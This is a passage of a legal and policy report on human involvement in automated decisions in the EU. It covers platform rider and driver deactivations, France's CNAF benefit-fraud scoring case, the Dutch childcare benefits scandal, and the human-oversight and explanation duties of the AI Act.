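Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, handled a case in which software determined how much work delivery riders could get. Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, scored its riders and let those with higher scores choose their working hours first. A rider with a low score could still have an open account but few desirable hours left to choose from.

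In 2021 the Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million. It objected in particular that riders had no proper way to obtain human intervention, give their side or contest a decision that shut them out of work. A platform without these safeguards breaks Article 22 even if an exception allows it to let software decide.

The Garante fined Foodinho another €5 million in 2024. It had opened the inquiry on its own initiative after press reports about a rider who died in a road accident in Florence. After the death, Foodinho deactivated the rider's account with a standard message. A person who reviewed the rider's file first would surely have stopped that message. Among other measures, the Garante ordered the company to rewrite the messages it sends when it blocks or deactivates an account.

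### Thousands of small decisions

Deactivation is a single event with an obvious consequence. Platforms also decide who gets each ride and what it pays, and it is much less clear how Article 22 applies to those decisions. A driver loses a negligible amount when software offers one €8 ride to someone else, but if this happens many times a week for a year, he may lose a substantial part of his income without being able to identify the decision that caused it.

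A Dutch foundation, Stichting WIE International, is asking a court to treat these decisions as prohibited too. The extract from its summons against Uber, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, covers people who have driven for Uber since 1 December 2020 in seven countries, including France. The foundation claims that Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention, and that no exception applies.

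The foundation commissioned the economic consultancy Oxera to estimate the damage, using ride data that drivers had requested. In Oxera's preliminary report, 48% of drivers in the Dutch data were earning less per hour than before, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British data, the share was 66.7% and the average loss £5,337. These figures come from one side of the dispute, and drivers who request their data may differ from those who do not. The foundation would still have to show that the automated decisions caused the losses.

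The Ola judgment of 2021 gives the foundation some support, because the court found that even deductions for individual rides were significant. But a deduction takes away money the driver has already earned under the contract, whereas a driver may have no right to any particular ride. It would also be impossible for an employee to approve every allocation while passengers wait. If Article 22 applies here, platforms will probably need an exception and effective safeguards. A human could review the pattern of a driver's rides over several months.

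### What it took to enforce the ban

The fine came six years after the complaint to the CNIL and about four years after Uber had stopped the practices. The drivers who sued in Amsterdam got their appeal judgments more than three years before the fine, but those judgments concerned only them.

A single driver would have had little to show the CNIL except a message that his account was inactive. Many reports of similar deactivations, together with the data that PersonalData.IO helped drivers recover, gave better grounds for suspecting an automated system. Confirming that suspicion still required an authority with the legal power to demand internal records and examine how the system worked. Drivers have no such power, and Uber had made it difficult for them to see even their own data.

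The complaint also depended on drivers knowing they had something to complain about. Nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know of their right to human intervention in automated decisions about them, according to a survey the Dutch authority published in April 2026. Even a complaint that reaches the right authority seldom ends in a penalty. The Netherlands imposed fines in 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023, according to Board statistics cited by PPC Land.

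None of the €825 million goes to the drivers, because administrative fines go to the state. PersonalData.IO's founder, Paul-Olivier Dehaye, told Reuters that his group is preparing a class action to seek compensation for the drivers.

### A stricter rule for platforms

The EU has since adopted a rule that would make much of the argument about Uber's suspensions unnecessary. Directive 2024/2831 of 23 October 2024, known as the Platform Work Directive, requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through a platform, or any other decision that causes them equivalent harm. The rule protects self-employed drivers as well as employees.

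A platform cannot rely on Article 22's exceptions for the driver's consent or the needs of the contract, because the directive requires a human decision regardless of either. This requirement applies even to suspensions too short to have a significant effect. A platform therefore could not let software alone suspend a driver for a suspected detour, even for an afternoon. The rule also seems to leave little room for an automatic emergency block, which could become a practical problem in the rare cases where minutes matter.

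According to Kaamel's summary of Articles 10 and 11, the directive also requires platforms to appoint people to oversee their automated systems, with the competence and authority to override them. The platform must give the worker reasons for a suspension or termination. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must in principle send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks.

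An employee who approves 300 suspensions an hour would only formally be making these decisions, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's treatment of Uber's reviews suggests how a court might respond. Pay and routine ride allocation may also remain automated under human oversight, so claims like the foundation's will still depend largely on Article 22.

Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In late August, IO+ reported that this was still under way across the EU. According to a private member's bill before the French Assemblée nationale, implementing the directive would save courts and workers time and money, since disputes in the French labour courts took more than 17 months on average in 2021. A directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company, so if a country has no implementing law in force by the deadline, a driver there who wants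 to challenge a platform's automated suspension will still have to rely mainly on Article 22, with its exceptions and disputed threshold.

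## Benefit fraud: when a score chooses whom officials investigate

Uber's software cut drivers off before any employee had looked at their files. The software at France's family benefits fund, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), has a smaller role. It scores every recipient's file each month, and inspectors then decide whom to investigate and whether anyone must repay money. Fifteen organisations have nevertheless asked the Conseil d'État to stop the scoring, partly because they regard the score itself as a fully automated decision.

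### What the score predicts

The score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the likelihood that the fund has overpaid someone. The 2018 version of the model, which the fund used until the end of 2025, counted only overpayments of at least €600 over six months. The fund looked for fraud when it began scoring in 2010, but the model now predicts overpayments whatever their cause. A mother who forgets to report that her son has moved out may receive the same overpayment as one who lies about it.

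Most of what outsiders know about the 2018 model comes from the *Requête introductive d'instance*, a court application that the digital rights association La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations filed in October 2024. It presents one side's case, but its technical account relies largely on the fund's own letters, public statements and older source code.

The fund's inspectors examine 10,500 randomly chosen files each year for a survey. To build the model, the fund separated the files with a large overpayment from the rest, analysed 4,360 variables for each recipient and kept 41. Random selection is a strength because a model trained only on past investigations would partly reflect whom inspectors already suspected.

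The model is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted facts about a person and converts the total into a probability:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₁x₄₁

Here p is the score, each x is a fact about the recipient and each b is its weight. Increasing an x by one unit multiplies the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), by eᵇ, which statisticians call the odds ratio.

In an invented example, a recipient starts with a score of 0.20, or odds of 0.25. One characteristic with an odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 0.5 and raises the score to 0.33. A second such characteristic raises it to 0.50 and a third to 0.67. None of the three would look alarming alone, but together they could put the file near the top of an inspector's list. Even if the score is a perfectly accurate probability, a third of the people who score 0.67 have no such overpayment.

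The model's 41 variables covered recipients' family, work, finances and housing, the benefits they received, the history of their file and the social and economic profile of their town. A new model replaced it in January 2026, and the fund published the new model's code. The new model leaves out nationality, sex, exact address, how often people contact the fund and whether it has inspected them before, according to LeBigData's *CAF : on sait enfin comment marche l'algorithme de contrôle du RSA*.

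Receiving the RSA, France's minimum income benefit, or the *prime d'activité*, a top-up for low earners, still raises the score. According to Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là*, the fund says this is because it recalculates these benefits every quarter from income that recipients declare, which creates more chances for error. That is plausible, and it also means poorer households face more checks because the rules for their benefits are more complicated.

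### From a score to a home visit

Each local office, known as a CAF, receives a list of high-scoring files, ranked from highest to lowest. The inspectors see the ranking but not the scores. According to the fund, an inspector then decides whether to open an investigation.

An investigation may involve checking documents or visiting the recipient's home. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique*, the organisations' reply of December 2025, inspectors may read any document in the home and question the neighbours, and have occasionally counted the toothbrushes in the bathroom. Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations* reports that payments may stop during the investigation. The inspector then decides whether the recipient was overpaid, and can also find that the fund owes the recipient money.

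The fund stresses how little it uses the score. Fewer than 1% of its 31.5 million checks in 2024 began with the score, according to Clubic's *La CAF révèle enfin comment fonctionne l'algorithme qui déclenche les contrôles*. But that total is more than two checks for each of the 13.8 million households, so the great majority must be far lighter than a home visit. Comparing inspections with households gives a better sense of scale. In 2021 the score led to 254,158 inspections, about one for every 54 households that received benefits. La Quadrature du Net maintains that most inspections of this kind take place at the recipient's home.

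### Is the selection a decision?

If Article 22 applies only to the decision to reclaim money, the fund has a strong position. An inspector who has visited the home and read the bank statements has the information, and usually the time, to reach her own view. The organisations therefore ask the court to consider an earlier step. They argue that calculating the score, which no human takes part in, is itself the decision, and that the investigation that follows is its significant effect.

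They rely on SCHUFA, in which a credit score counted as a decision because lenders drew strongly on it. The fund replies that its inspectors do not follow the score closely enough. In February 2025 it gave the court figures on how many recipients it inspected within 12 months of scoring them. These are the results for the higher scores, as La Quadrature du Net reproduces them:

| Score | Share inspected within 12 months |
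|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 28% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 54% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 60% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 63% |

The fund points out that 37% of people in the group with the highest scores were not inspected. In SCHUFA, by contrast, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The organisations answer that Article 22 can apply even if some people above a certain score are not inspected, and that the chance of inspection clearly rises with the score. They also criticise the figures for combining local offices with different cut-offs and for mixing home visits with lighter inspections.

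The fund's own ethics committee is the source of a more damaging figure. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026) quotes the minutes of the committee's November 2025 meeting, which record that inspectors examine the top 1% of files "almost exhaustively" because the list is sorted by score. Both this and the 63% figure can be true, since they cover different groups. A score of 0.91 may put someone first on the list at one office and well below the cut-off at another.

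The score also works differently from the one in SCHUFA. A high CNAF score may not be enough to produce an inspection, but nobody gets onto the list without one. Whether the score plays a "determining role" could therefore depend on which group the court starts with. Starting with everyone who scored highly favours the fund, except at the very highest scores, while starting with everyone whom inspectors picked from the list favours the organisations.

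### Does an investigation affect someone enough?

The fund has argued that an investigation merely obliges the recipient to answer an inspector's requests. The Défenseur des droits, the rights ombudsman, rejected this argument in observations to the court in October 2025. It accepted that checking benefits is legitimate, but said that an investigation causes worry, intrudes on private life and can stigmatise the recipient. It concluded that the fund could not claim that an investigation has no significant effect.

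That seems right for a home visit. It is less obvious for a letter asking for one payslip, which may take ten minutes to answer, and the fund's figures don't separate letters from visits. If the Conseil d'État accepts that only the more intrusive inspections meet the threshold, it will have to decide how to classify a score that can lead to either. When the fund computes the score, it doesn't know which kind of inspection will follow, much as the length of a suspension was unknown when Uber's software triggered it.

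The organisations also argue before the court that Article 22 applies if the score significantly affects who faces an inspection. If it has no such effect, they say, the fund is processing the data of more than 32 million people, including recipients' children, for no good reason, which the GDPR also forbids. This argument is clever but not conclusive. A tool can usefully change the order in which inspectors look at files without settling what happens to any of them, so the fund could defend it as necessary.

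The list may also influence the inspection itself. The sociologist Vincent Dubois, who studied inspections for the fund, found that inspectors tend to treat a file's selection as a presumption of fraud and investigate accordingly. One employee told him, "if I'm here, it's because there's something, so I have to find it". The model isn't designed to detect fraud, so an inspector who starts from that presumption has misread the list. This weakens the fund's argument that everything after the score is independent human judgement, although one can't tell from an interview how often the presumption changes a result.

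### Why the organisations say the French exception does not help

If the score is a decision under Article 22, the fund needs an exception. The obvious candidate is Article 47 of the French Data Protection Act, which allows some administrative decisions to be fully automated. The organisations argue that Article 47 does not apply. They say the score is a decision under the GDPR, where the term has its own EU meaning, but not an administrative decision under French law.

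The fund argues that only an administrative act can be a decision under the GDPR. This would keep the score outside Article 22, but it seems hard to reconcile with SCHUFA, in which a private company's calculation counted as a decision. Together, the organisations' arguments would leave the fund subject to the ban and unable to use the exception that France wrote for public authorities. The court could avoid that result by reading "administrative decision" in Article 47 as broadly as the CJEU read "decision". The fund would then have to meet Article 47's conditions, including telling people about the algorithm and using no sensitive data.

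### Who comes high on the list

Besides invoking Article 22, the organisations accuse the fund of discrimination, and they can point to the fund's own statistics as evidence. An internal study from October 2025 compared the 5% of households with the highest scores to all households. La Quadrature du Net reports that people on the RSA, housing benefit and the allowance for disabled children were over-represented among the high scorers under both the old and new models.

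The fund had considered using receipt of the disabled child allowance in its new model but left it out because it was too weakly related to actual overpayments. Families who receive the allowance still appear disproportionately often among the highest risk scores, presumably because other variables, such as the number of benefits they receive or changes in their working hours, partly stand in for it. Removing a sensitive variable therefore does not show that a model treats the group equally.

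The fund told the court that the study was not reliable. It also acknowledged that its targeting tends "by construction" to reach low-income households more than better-off ones, and warned that selecting files at random or by payment size would shift the burden to other groups. The ombudsman concluded that the fund had not shown that inspecting protected groups more heavily was necessary and appropriate, or that there was no indirect discrimination.

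An inspector cannot correct this kind of problem from the files she is given. She can check whether a single mother's declaration is accurate, but someone has to examine the selection as a whole to find out that single mothers appear on the list too often.

### Where the case stands

Ten more organisations announced their support in January 2026, according to the Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026). The coalition said in a statement published by the trade union Solidaires (2026) that the written phase would end that month and that it expected a public hearing in the spring. It wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the CJEU, whose answer would apply throughout the EU. There was no sign of a published ruling by early October 2026.

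The CNIL appears among the bodies notified of the case, but does not seem to have stated publicly whether the score is a fully automated decision. It examined the tool in 2010 and treated it as a use of personal data. That review is of little help now, because it predates Article 22 and the tool's purpose has since changed.

The organisations have had to argue much of this without seeing the model they were challenging. La Quadrature du Net asked for the source code in 2022 and received two outdated versions the next year, with some variables hidden. The fund published the new model's code in January 2026, but not its training data. A few days later, La Quadrature du Net was still asking for the 2018 version.

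### What the ombudsman found in other public services

The CNAF case is unusual partly because someone brought it. *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024), a report by the Defender of Rights, France's ombudsman, notes that the ombudsman receives few complaints about algorithms. People complain about the result, since they usually cannot see how an authority reached it. Some complaints still pointed to problems that may be systemic, especially with Affelnet, which allocates school places.

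The ombudsman was particularly concerned about decisions that authorities call "partially automated", a label that implies an official takes part. In some procedures the ombudsman found no real intervention by an official, and in others officials tended to approve the system's result without questioning it. The ombudsman recommended clearer criteria for what officials must do, so that they are genuinely involved in individual decisions.

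The report distinguishes checks on a system from checks on individual decisions, and the CNAF has both. Its ethics committee, which includes representatives of benefit recipients, lawyers and technical experts, reviews the algorithms, while inspectors examine individual cases. The committee can notice that one group appears too often on the lists, but it will not notice that a particular recipient is there because of a typing error. An inspector may notice the error, but possibly only after arriving at the recipient's home.

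The ombudsman acknowledges that officials, like software, can discriminate, and that explicit criteria can make decisions less arbitrary, for example when a town allocates nursery places. But it thinks public authorities need to take more care than companies, because people generally cannot switch to a different benefits office.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch officials took part in the decisions that ruined families in the childcare benefits scandal. From 2013, the benefits office of the Dutch tax administration gave applications a risk score using a model that learned from earlier cases. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The model sent the highest-scoring applications to officials for a manual check, but did not itself stop payments or reclaim money.

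Officials demanded evidence from parents. If a parent could not prove that she had paid a small part of the childcare costs herself, they often reclaimed the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. They believed that the law left them no choice, and the highest administrative court agreed until 2019. Officials also recorded that many parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which shut those parents out of ordinary repayment plans.

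Officials suspected many parents without using the model. A fraud team investigated childminding agencies that it distrusted and stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents who used them. The scandal as a whole harmed tens of thousands of families, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021.

Human involvement failed here for two reasons. First, officials who checked a high-scoring application did not learn why the model had selected it, according to a 2021 investigation by Amnesty International, whose French branch is one of the organisations suing the CNAF. They could not tell whether the reason was a suspicious invoice or only a foreign passport. Better information might have helped with that. Second, even a fully informed official who found a genuine mistake worth €200 in a parent's file would still have reclaimed everything. The model affected who had to face those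 rules, but the rules and the officials who applied them made the consequences so severe.

The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It could reach this conclusion without finding that software had made the final decision, because the rest of the GDPR applies to a risk score whether or not Article 22 does.

### Putting a person between the list and the visit

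Officials only need to review the files that may lead to an investigation, not all 13.8 million monthly scores, which nobody could meaningfully review. If an inspector had spent 15 minutes on each of the 254,158 files behind the CNAF's inspections in 2021, before contacting the recipient, the work would have taken about 63,500 hours, or roughly 40 full-time jobs across the country. Inspectors would recover some of that time by skipping visits that the review showed to be unnecessary.

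For this to count as more than a formality, the inspector would need to know why the file was on the list and be free not to investigate. She might see that a sudden fall in income matches a redundancy letter already in the file, and drop the case. Some of the fund's inspectors may already work this way. The fund could show this by recording how often they decline to open an investigation and why. Nearly all files in the top 1% are inspected, which suggests that inspectors rarely decline those.

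Article 22 requires any of this only if the score is a decision. If the Conseil d'État or the CJEU holds that it is, the ruling will have consequences well beyond family benefits, because tax authorities also use algorithms to choose whom to investigate. If it is not, a benefits office can let software choose everyone it investigates, including those whose homes it visits, and still comply with Article 22, provided that a human decides what each person owes.

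## The EU AI Act: oversight built into high-risk systems

The dispute over the CNAF's software is about whether a score counts as a decision. Even if it does not, a benefits office would still have oversight duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk and requires that people can oversee those systems while they run, whether the software decides alone or only advises an official. In Alliancy's *Services d'État*, Éric Delisle, the CNIL's head of legal affairs, explains that the GDPR focuses on the person whose data an organisation uses, whereas the AI Act regulates the system as a product.

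The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and the earliest now start on 2 December 2027.

### Which uses are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended use appears in Annex III of the Act. Annex III covers many of the decisions in the earlier cases, including those about education, jobs, credit and public benefits. The European Commission's *Employment* and *Essential Services* pages give examples, and in most of them, whether the system is high-risk depends on how much the software influences the result.

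| Area | High-risk | Outside the category or exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Scoring and ranking CVs, even if recruiters may override the ranking | Scheduling interviews |
| Credit | Scoring a person's creditworthiness for a consumer loan or mortgage, even if a separate agency computes the score | Valuing the property offered as security |
| Benefits | Flagging applications for possible fraud, even if an official then investigates | Translating applications |
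| Policing | Ranking emergency calls to the police by urgency | Transcribing emergency calls |

Annex III also covers tools that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence, and systems that recognise faces at a distance.

The hiring example shows how far the Act departs from Article 22, because the ranking tool is high-risk even if a recruiter genuinely assesses every candidate. The benefits example resembles the CNAF's score, although it concerns new applications and the CNAF scores people who already receive benefits. However, the Commission also mentions tools for determining whether an authority should reduce or reclaim a benefit.

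The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of high-risk systems but warn that a system's inclusion does not make its use lawful, since other laws still apply. One example is a tutoring platform whose software suspends a tutor's account for a month after three weeks of scores below 4 out of 5, and deactivates it permanently if low ratings persist. This is very close to what Uber did. The tutoring platform would also have to comply with Article 22 and the Platform Work Directive.

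Unlike Article 22, the Act covers only software that infers from its input how to produce an output. A fixed income cut-off and Admission Post-Bac would probably both fall outside that definition, although Article 22 covers them.

Some Annex III systems are exempt from the high-risk duties because they do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption, according to the text of Article 6 on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A provider who relies on the exemption must document why the system qualifies.

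Whether a tool is exempt from high-risk classification can depend on the work a person actually does. The Commission exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. If the official has sixty files a day and reads only the summaries, that reason no longer applies.

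### What Article 14 requires

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 mainly addresses the provider. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, begins with a general duty to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

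Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. According to Recital 73 of the Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the measures should include, where appropriate, built-in limits that the system cannot override.

Paragraph 4 lists what the product must enable the overseers to do. A tool that ranks job applicants illustrates each point.

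- (a) They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. A recruiter needs to know that the tool often misreads foreign diplomas, and must be able to notice if it suddenly gives every graduate of one school a zero.
- (b) They must be able to remain aware of automation bias. The provider might explain the risk in training material or show a reminder next to the ranking. This is the weakest of the five clauses, because a recruiter can know about the bias and still follow the tool.
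- (c) They must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 72 could mean that the candidate meets 72% of the criteria or that she ranks above 72% of applicants, and a recruiter who confuses the two will misjudge her.
- (d) They must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output, in any particular situation. A tool that rejected low scorers and deleted their CVs before a recruiter could intervene would make this impossible.
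- (e) They must be able to intervene or stop the system safely. For a hiring tool, this could mean halting the automatic rejection emails while keeping the pending applications in the queue.

The provider must do all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", so how much a particular product needs is open to argument. Paragraph 4 also doesn't require anyone to open an individual applicant's file. One supervisor watching a dashboard could satisfy it while the software rejects thousands of applicants, although those rejections would still be fully automated decisions under Article 22.

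### Two people for a face match

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes systems that compare faces in a crowd with a database. Statewatch's *Annex I* shows that the rule does not cover systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. It therefore does not apply to a gate that compares a traveller with her own passport.

At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. This is the only case in which Article 14 requires human intervention before every decision.

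The benefit depends on how independent the two checks are. Suppose each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only one false match in a hundred. If they make the same mistakes because they are looking at the same blurred photograph, the second check adds almost nothing. The word "separately" suggests that the second person should not simply countersign the first one's conclusion.

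A large exception lets EU or national lawmakers waive the two-person requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. These are among the areas where a false match can do the most harm.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out other limits for police who search recorded footage. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they need authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours from a court or an administrative authority whose decision is binding. They do not need it to identify a potential suspect for the first time from objective facts linked to the offence. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

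The police also may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the match, even when the second check is waived. This is close to Article 22's rule.

### Who supplies what for a hiring tool

Suppose a logistics company receives 4,000 applications for 40 supervisor jobs and buys software that scores each applicant from 0 to 100. The developer is the provider and the logistics company is the deployer. The developer's tests show that the software underrates people who gained their experience abroad.

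The developer has to make the product meet Article 14. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* traces this duty to Article 16. The developer must explain the weakness in the instructions, help recruiters interpret a score and give them a way to overrule it. If the instructions leave the weakness out, the hiring company may lose good candidates even if it assigns an excellent recruiter with plenty of time. A recruiter who sees a score of 38 for a woman who ran a depot in Morocco has no particular reason to distrust it.

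Article 26 requires the logistics company to assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to follow the developer's instructions. If the company gives one recruiter 400 applications a day, the developer's warning will appear on her screen, but she will have no time to act on it. Unlike the CNIL's questions for lenders, Article 26 does not mention time, though a recruiter without enough of it arguably lacks the necessary support.

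The company must also monitor how the tool works and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Any input data it controls must be relevant and sufficiently representative. The company must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. If the system also affects existing employees, for example when they apply for promotion, the company must inform them and their representatives before using it.

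Monitoring matters because the recruiters may be the first to notice that candidates from one agency always score badly, but only the developer can correct the model. If the company has reason to think that the tool may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider or distributor and the supervisory authority without undue delay, and suspend use. If it doesn't report the problem, other employers will go on using the same faulty ranking.

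A deployer can also become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank CVs could therefore take on the provider's duties, including the documentation for Article 14, which it would struggle to write about someone else's model.

However, the chatbot's developer may already be responsible. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a developer cannot rely on terms of service that exclude recruitment if its advertising promotes the chatbot for recruitment. The exclusion must be clear and consistent across everything the developer publishes about the system.

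### An explanation even when a human decided

As the Parcoursup and Dun & Bradstreet cases showed, people can lose the GDPR right to an explanation of an automated decision once a human takes a real part in it. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. It applies when a deployer makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output, so it also covers a recruiter who consults a ranking and then decides herself.

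According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then get a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The rejected depot manager could learn, for example, that the company interviewed only people who scored above 60, and that her foreign experience earned her no points.

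The right in Article 86 covers Annex III systems except those for critical infrastructure, and EU or national law can create further exceptions. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects it to have limited practical effect because it stands "in the shadow" of the GDPR's equivalent. That seems right for fully automated decisions, but it understates the right's value to people whose cases a human decided with the help of software.

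Article 86 may leave a gap in credit decisions. It gives a right against the deployer about its own decision. In the Commission's example, the deployer is the agency that computes the credit score, but a lender uses that score to decide on the loan. The lender could argue that it only bought a score and did not deploy an AI system. After SCHUFA, the applicant could reply that the agency also made a decision, but this argument works only if the lender drew strongly on the score.

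*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. But Article 86 does not itself give people a right to a new decision or a human review. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, people can complain to the authority that supervises AI systems if they have grounds to think that someone has broken the Act. That authority can act against a faulty hiring tool, but a rejected applicant would have to rely on another law to get her application reopened.

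### Articles 14 and 22 compared

| | Article 22 of the GDPR | Article 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A fully automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | A high-risk AI system, whether or not a human makes the final decision |
| Addressee | The controller | The provider; Article 26 adds duties for the deployer |
| Timing of the human role | Before the decision, or on request afterwards if an exception permits automation | Available throughout use; before each decision only for remote biometric identification |
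| Remedy for the person | Human review, a chance to comment and a right to contest | None in Article 14 itself; explanation under Article 86 and a complaint to the authority |
| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives 3% of turnover as the maximum fine for breaching the Act's transparency duties. Article 99 of the Act sets the same maximum for providers and deployers who breach their duties for high-risk systems. For a company with Uber's 2025 turnover, the maximum would be about €1.34 billion, compared with €1.78 billion under the GDPR.

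Complying with Article 14 of the AI Act does not establish compliance with Article 22 of the GDPR, or the reverse. A bank whose software refuses loans without human involvement can have a trained supervisor and a stop button and still breach Article 22 if no exception covers the refusals. If loan officers genuinely decide every application, Article 22 does not apply, but the bank's AI scoring tool still needs the oversight features that Article 14 requires.

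### When the duties start and who enforces them

Regulation 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties. The National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems, including those for hiring, credit and policing. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the delay was meant to leave time for technical standards and other support.

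It is less clear when people can start using Article 86. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and according to the Commission's draft guidelines, the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is postponed too. If an applicant asks for an explanation before December 2027, the deployer will therefore probably reply that no system is high-risk yet.

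Many existing systems will have more time to comply, or may never have to. The Act covers a high-risk system already in use when the rules start only if its design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using an old hiring tool for years without complying. Systems for public authorities must comply eventually, and the draft guidelines give 2 August 2030 as their deadline. If the CNAF's January 2026 model counts as a high-risk AI system, the fund may have nearly four years before Article 14 applies to the model, unless it redesigns the model sooner.

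National authorities will supervise most of these systems, while the Commission's AI Office handles general-purpose models. France's plan of September 2025 gave the coordinating role to the DGCCRF, the economy ministry's consumer protection and anti-fraud directorate. According to LeMagIT's *IA et définition des données personnelles*, the CNIL did not have a leading role under that plan, but in February 2026 the government restored it to a prominent one through an amendment in the Senate. The CNIL's exact share of the supervision depends on the final French law.

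The Act limits which authorities France can choose to supervise high-risk systems. For those used in policing and border control, each country must appoint its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence, so the CNIL, France's data protection authority, is the natural candidate. Financial supervisors normally oversee the systems that banks use to provide financial services. The French banking supervisor, the ACPR, would therefore usually check a lender's scoring tool under the AI Act, while the CNIL would check the same lender under Article 22 of the GDPR.

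Marie-Laure Denis, the CNIL's president, has named biometrics, employment, education and immigration as high-risk areas that call for more vigilance. She has also expressed reservations about giving the AI Office exclusive powers in certain areas, because this could displace national authorities and restrict their investigations. The July amendment expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

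Organisations subject to both the AI Act and the GDPR are still waiting for official advice on how to apply them together. The European Data Protection Board and European Data Protection Supervisor announced in January 2026 that they would issue joint guidelines with the Commission later that year. In March, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that a draft for public consultation would appear within months. By June, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) expected a draft soon and possibly a final version by the end of the year. There was no sign of a published draft by early October. The separate proposal to reword Article 22 of the GDPR could affect what the guidelines need to cover.

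### Can the overseers do the job?

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but it sets no test of whether they do. A provider can cite its manual and override button, and an employer can cite its training certificates, but these would not show whether recruiters notice the good candidates whom the software has ranked too low.

The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible checks, from simple checklists to costly empirical studies of whether oversight works. A checklist would be cheap and easy to apply consistently, but the inattentive loan officers in the earlier example could pass it if they had taken a course and had a button to press. An empirical study would reveal their inattention.

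The split between provider and deployer makes such a test harder to organise. A developer might find that recruiters testing its hiring tool in a laboratory catch 80% of the wrong rankings, but that is weak evidence of how many an employer's staff would catch with 30 seconds per CV. The employer can test its own staff, but may not know enough about the model's typical errors to plant realistic ones. A convincing test would need both the developer's knowledge of where the tool fails and the employer's working conditions.

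Defenders of the Act can answer that oversight was never meant to manage every risk. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* makes this point, and Article 14 itself refers to risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. A single pass mark would also make little sense for systems as different as a CV ranker and a face recognition camera. These are good arguments against one universal threshold, but weaker arguments against measuring oversight at all, especially since experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that awareness of the bias is enough.

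Standards and guidance could supply the missing tests, but they have not done so yet. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management. A provider that follows it is presumed to meet Article 17, but the presumption does not cover whether its product satisfies Article 14. The Commission is planning further guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers. In the meantime, an employer could borrow the CNIL's idea of fictitious files and include candidates whom the tool has clearly ranked too low.

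## Experiments: do human reviewers correct the system?

An employer that plants fictitious candidates among the real ones can find out how many of the software's mistakes its recruiters catch. It also needs to know how many correct results they overturn, because recruiters who catch many mistakes can still introduce more than they fix.

### When review reduces errors

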